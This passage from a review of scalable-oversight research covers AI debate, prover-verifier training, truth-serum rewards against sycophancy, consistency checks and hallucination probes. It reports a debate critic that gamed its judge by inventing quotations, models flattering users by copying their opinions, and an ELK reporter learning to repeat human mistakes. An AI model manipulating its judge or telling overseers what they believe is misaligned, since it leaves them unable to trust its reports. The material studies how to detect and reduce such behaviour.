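The critic's reward also encouraged it to mislead the judge. In early runs, it wrote at great length and won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to teach debaters to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them. They tested only maths, and the judge and the debaters had similar training.

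Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without training any of them. In three pairs, the judge became clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because it accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong ones. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairs, where debate had no effect. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

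People may gain more from debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known technologies. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve after a conversation with a single model that argued for one answer. Even after a debate, their accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this drop could be due to chance.

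In the studies by Kenton and Carro, both debaters were copies of one model. Unlike ordinary AI feedback, debate gives the copies an incentive to reveal errors they can detect, but it can't reveal an error that neither detects.

### Training for checkable arguments

Prover-verifier training aims to make a model's answers easier to check. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell right ones from wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school maths in 2024. They sometimes rewarded the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and sometimes for wrong ones that it accepted. As the verifier got better at spotting wrong solutions, correct ones had to be clear enough for it to tell the difference. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the training also made solutions easier for people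 to check in limited time.

Training one model both to solve problems and to explain its solutions simply can make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models. One solves the problem and is kept fixed, while the other learns to rewrite the solution in a checkable form. The rewritten solutions looked clearer and were no less accurate, but no one has yet measured whether people check them more reliably.

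The verifier in Kirchner's experiment learned from known answers. This training helps with questions that have no known answers only if the habit of writing checkable arguments carries over to them.

### Scoring answers by other answers

Economists have long studied how to reward honest reports that nobody can verify. Their approach, called peer prediction, scores a person's report by how it relates to other people's reports. In Miller and colleagues' 2005 version, a report scores well if it helps to predict someone else's. The scorer must know in advance how likely each report is. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) avoids that requirement by asking each person to answer and to predict how everyone else will answer.

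An answer earns

$$I = \ln\frac{\bar x}{\bar y},$$

where $\bar x$ is the share of people who gave it and $\bar y$ is the average predicted share (a geometric mean). Suppose 60% of a group name Lippershey as the telescope's inventor and 40% name Galileo, but everyone predicted 45% and 55%. Lippershey then earns $\ln(0.60/0.45)$, or 0.29, and Galileo earns $\ln(0.40/0.55)$, or −0.32. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

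The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, even if they aren't the most common. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who favour Lippershey expect that answer to be more common than everyone else does. From each person's point of view, their honest answer is therefore the one most likely to be more common than predicted. Prelec proved that honesty is a stable strategy in a large group whose members reason this way from shared assumptions.

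In August 2026, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy used this score as a reward in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. Their "group" was 64 answers from one small model, SmolLM3-3B, to the same true-or-false question, each with a prediction attached. Every training prompt included a user's opinion. They expected an answer copied from the user to earn less on average than one based on what the model had learned. The training did not use an answer key.

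Before training, adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of test questions, compared with 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Wei, Huang and colleagues' synthetic data method, which trains on correct answers, reduced the share of changed answers to 1% with about an eightieth of the computing power.

The result comes from a single training run and 100 test questions. On three of four other small models, the same training barely changed sycophancy on this test, although all five models held their positions for longer in conversations with repeated pushback. It's also unclear why the method works. A version that rewarded only accurate predictions reduced sycophancy by nearly as much, even though that reward doesn't depend on the model's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have contributed, because it described a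 reward for surprisingly common answers.

All 64 answers come from the same parameters, so they can't correct the model's misconceptions. If every answer names Galileo and each was predicted with certainty, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. The theory also gives the same score to a group that always tells the truth and to one that always states the opposite, so Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the model starting out mostly honest. The method is therefore much better suited to correcting sycophancy, where the model often has the right answer and drops it, than to correcting ignorance.

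### Agreement and contradiction within one model

A simpler approach, self-consistency, samples many answers to one question and keeps the most common one. The level of agreement can also be used to measure confidence. This measure worked fairly well for Jain and colleagues' judge, but Huang, Li and colleagues found that agreement hardly distinguished right from wrong answers in finished models. Web search may explain part of the difference, because each run of the judge could find new evidence.

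Some researchers have also used the majority answer as a training reward. If a model names Galileo in 60% of its answers, this reward pushes it towards naming him every time.

Contradictions are better evidence than agreement. If a model accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, it must be wrong about one of them, and a program can detect this without doing any arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to find errors that two models shared. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. But if both accept only the false statement, the check can't distinguish their answers from agreement on the truth. If a model were trained to be consistent, a larger share of its errors would be undetectable in this way.

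### Rewards from internal features

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Developers train probes on labelled examples, such as claims marked true or false. In 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, used probes to reduce hallucination in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and described the work in *Features as Rewards*.

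Goodfire had Gemma write long factual answers, then had Gemini 2.5 use web search to label the claims. Goodfire used these labels to train one set of probes to find claims that were likely to be false. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma wrote a correction or retraction directly into its answer. Other probes scored these repairs, and their scores were the reward for reinforcement learning.

On 999 new prompts, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure depends on running the probes while the model answers and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each repair. Goodfire attributes about 10 of the 58 percentage points to the trained model making fewer false claims, 12.5 to the repairs themselves, and 35 to the effect of repairs on the rest of the answer, since a model that has just corrected a false date is less likely to build on it. Without repairs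 in the text, the reduction was 31%.

The main advantage was cost. Training took about 360 steps and $2,500. Goodfire estimates that the same money would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini and web search as the judge.

### Whether an internal signal is a second source

One objection to checking a model's answers against its internals is that both come from the same training. If Gemma learned the Galileo legend, its activations may represent the legend as true, and a probe will then label it true. Gorbett and colleagues' comparison of probes with the yes-or-no answers of 15 open models supports this objection. Two probes both labeled 9.1% of false claims true, compared with 13.3% for two models' answers, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as strongly correlated as those in the answers. Pairing probes from different model families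 lowered the correlation but barely changed the share of false claims that both labeled true.

A model may internally represent an error that its answer doesn't reveal. Fiction and role-play require models to write false statements, and post-training may have rewarded fluent guesses. In the simulated shop, a model could correctly identify whether a product had a feature and still misdescribe it to the shopper. In such cases, a probe could reveal information missing from the answer. In Goodfire's case, the labels also included outside information, because Gemini had searched the web. The probes learned which internal patterns accompanied claims that failed that search, then used those patterns to assess new claims with little computation.

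The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which the Alignment Research Center posed in 2021, shows what the reply has to assume. In the Center's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The system might represent the theft internally, so its developer trains a "reporter" to read its internals and answer "Is the diamond still there?" People watching the camera supply the training labels.

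The reporter could learn to state either what the system represents about the diamond or what a person watching the camera would believe. These two reporters give the same answers whenever the people are right. When the people are fooled, training on their labels rewards the reporter that repeats their mistake, so more labels of the same kind won't help.

A probe for hallucinations can therefore serve as an independent check on human judgement only if the model represents whether a claim is true separately from whether people would believe it, and the probe picks up truth rather than believability. The first condition may not always hold, since Wen, Zhong and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on wrong programs. The second depends on having some labels for cases where truth and believability differ. Goodfire's labels probably include such cases, because a search can refute a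 claim that sounds right, but they also repeat any misconception that the web pages share.

The probe must also keep working on questions that nobody can label. Goodfire tested its probes on new prompts from the same collection, all about facts that a search could largely settle. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two probes had both accepted. It scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of question, where 0.5 is chance, but only about 0.65 on new ones. Training a model against a probe can also weaken the probe, although Goodfire's probes still worked after training.

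Researchers could test the most important assumption directly by training a probe on labels from people who hold known misconceptions, using a model that answers the same questions correctly. If the probe marked the Galileo answer as true, it would have learned what the raters believe.
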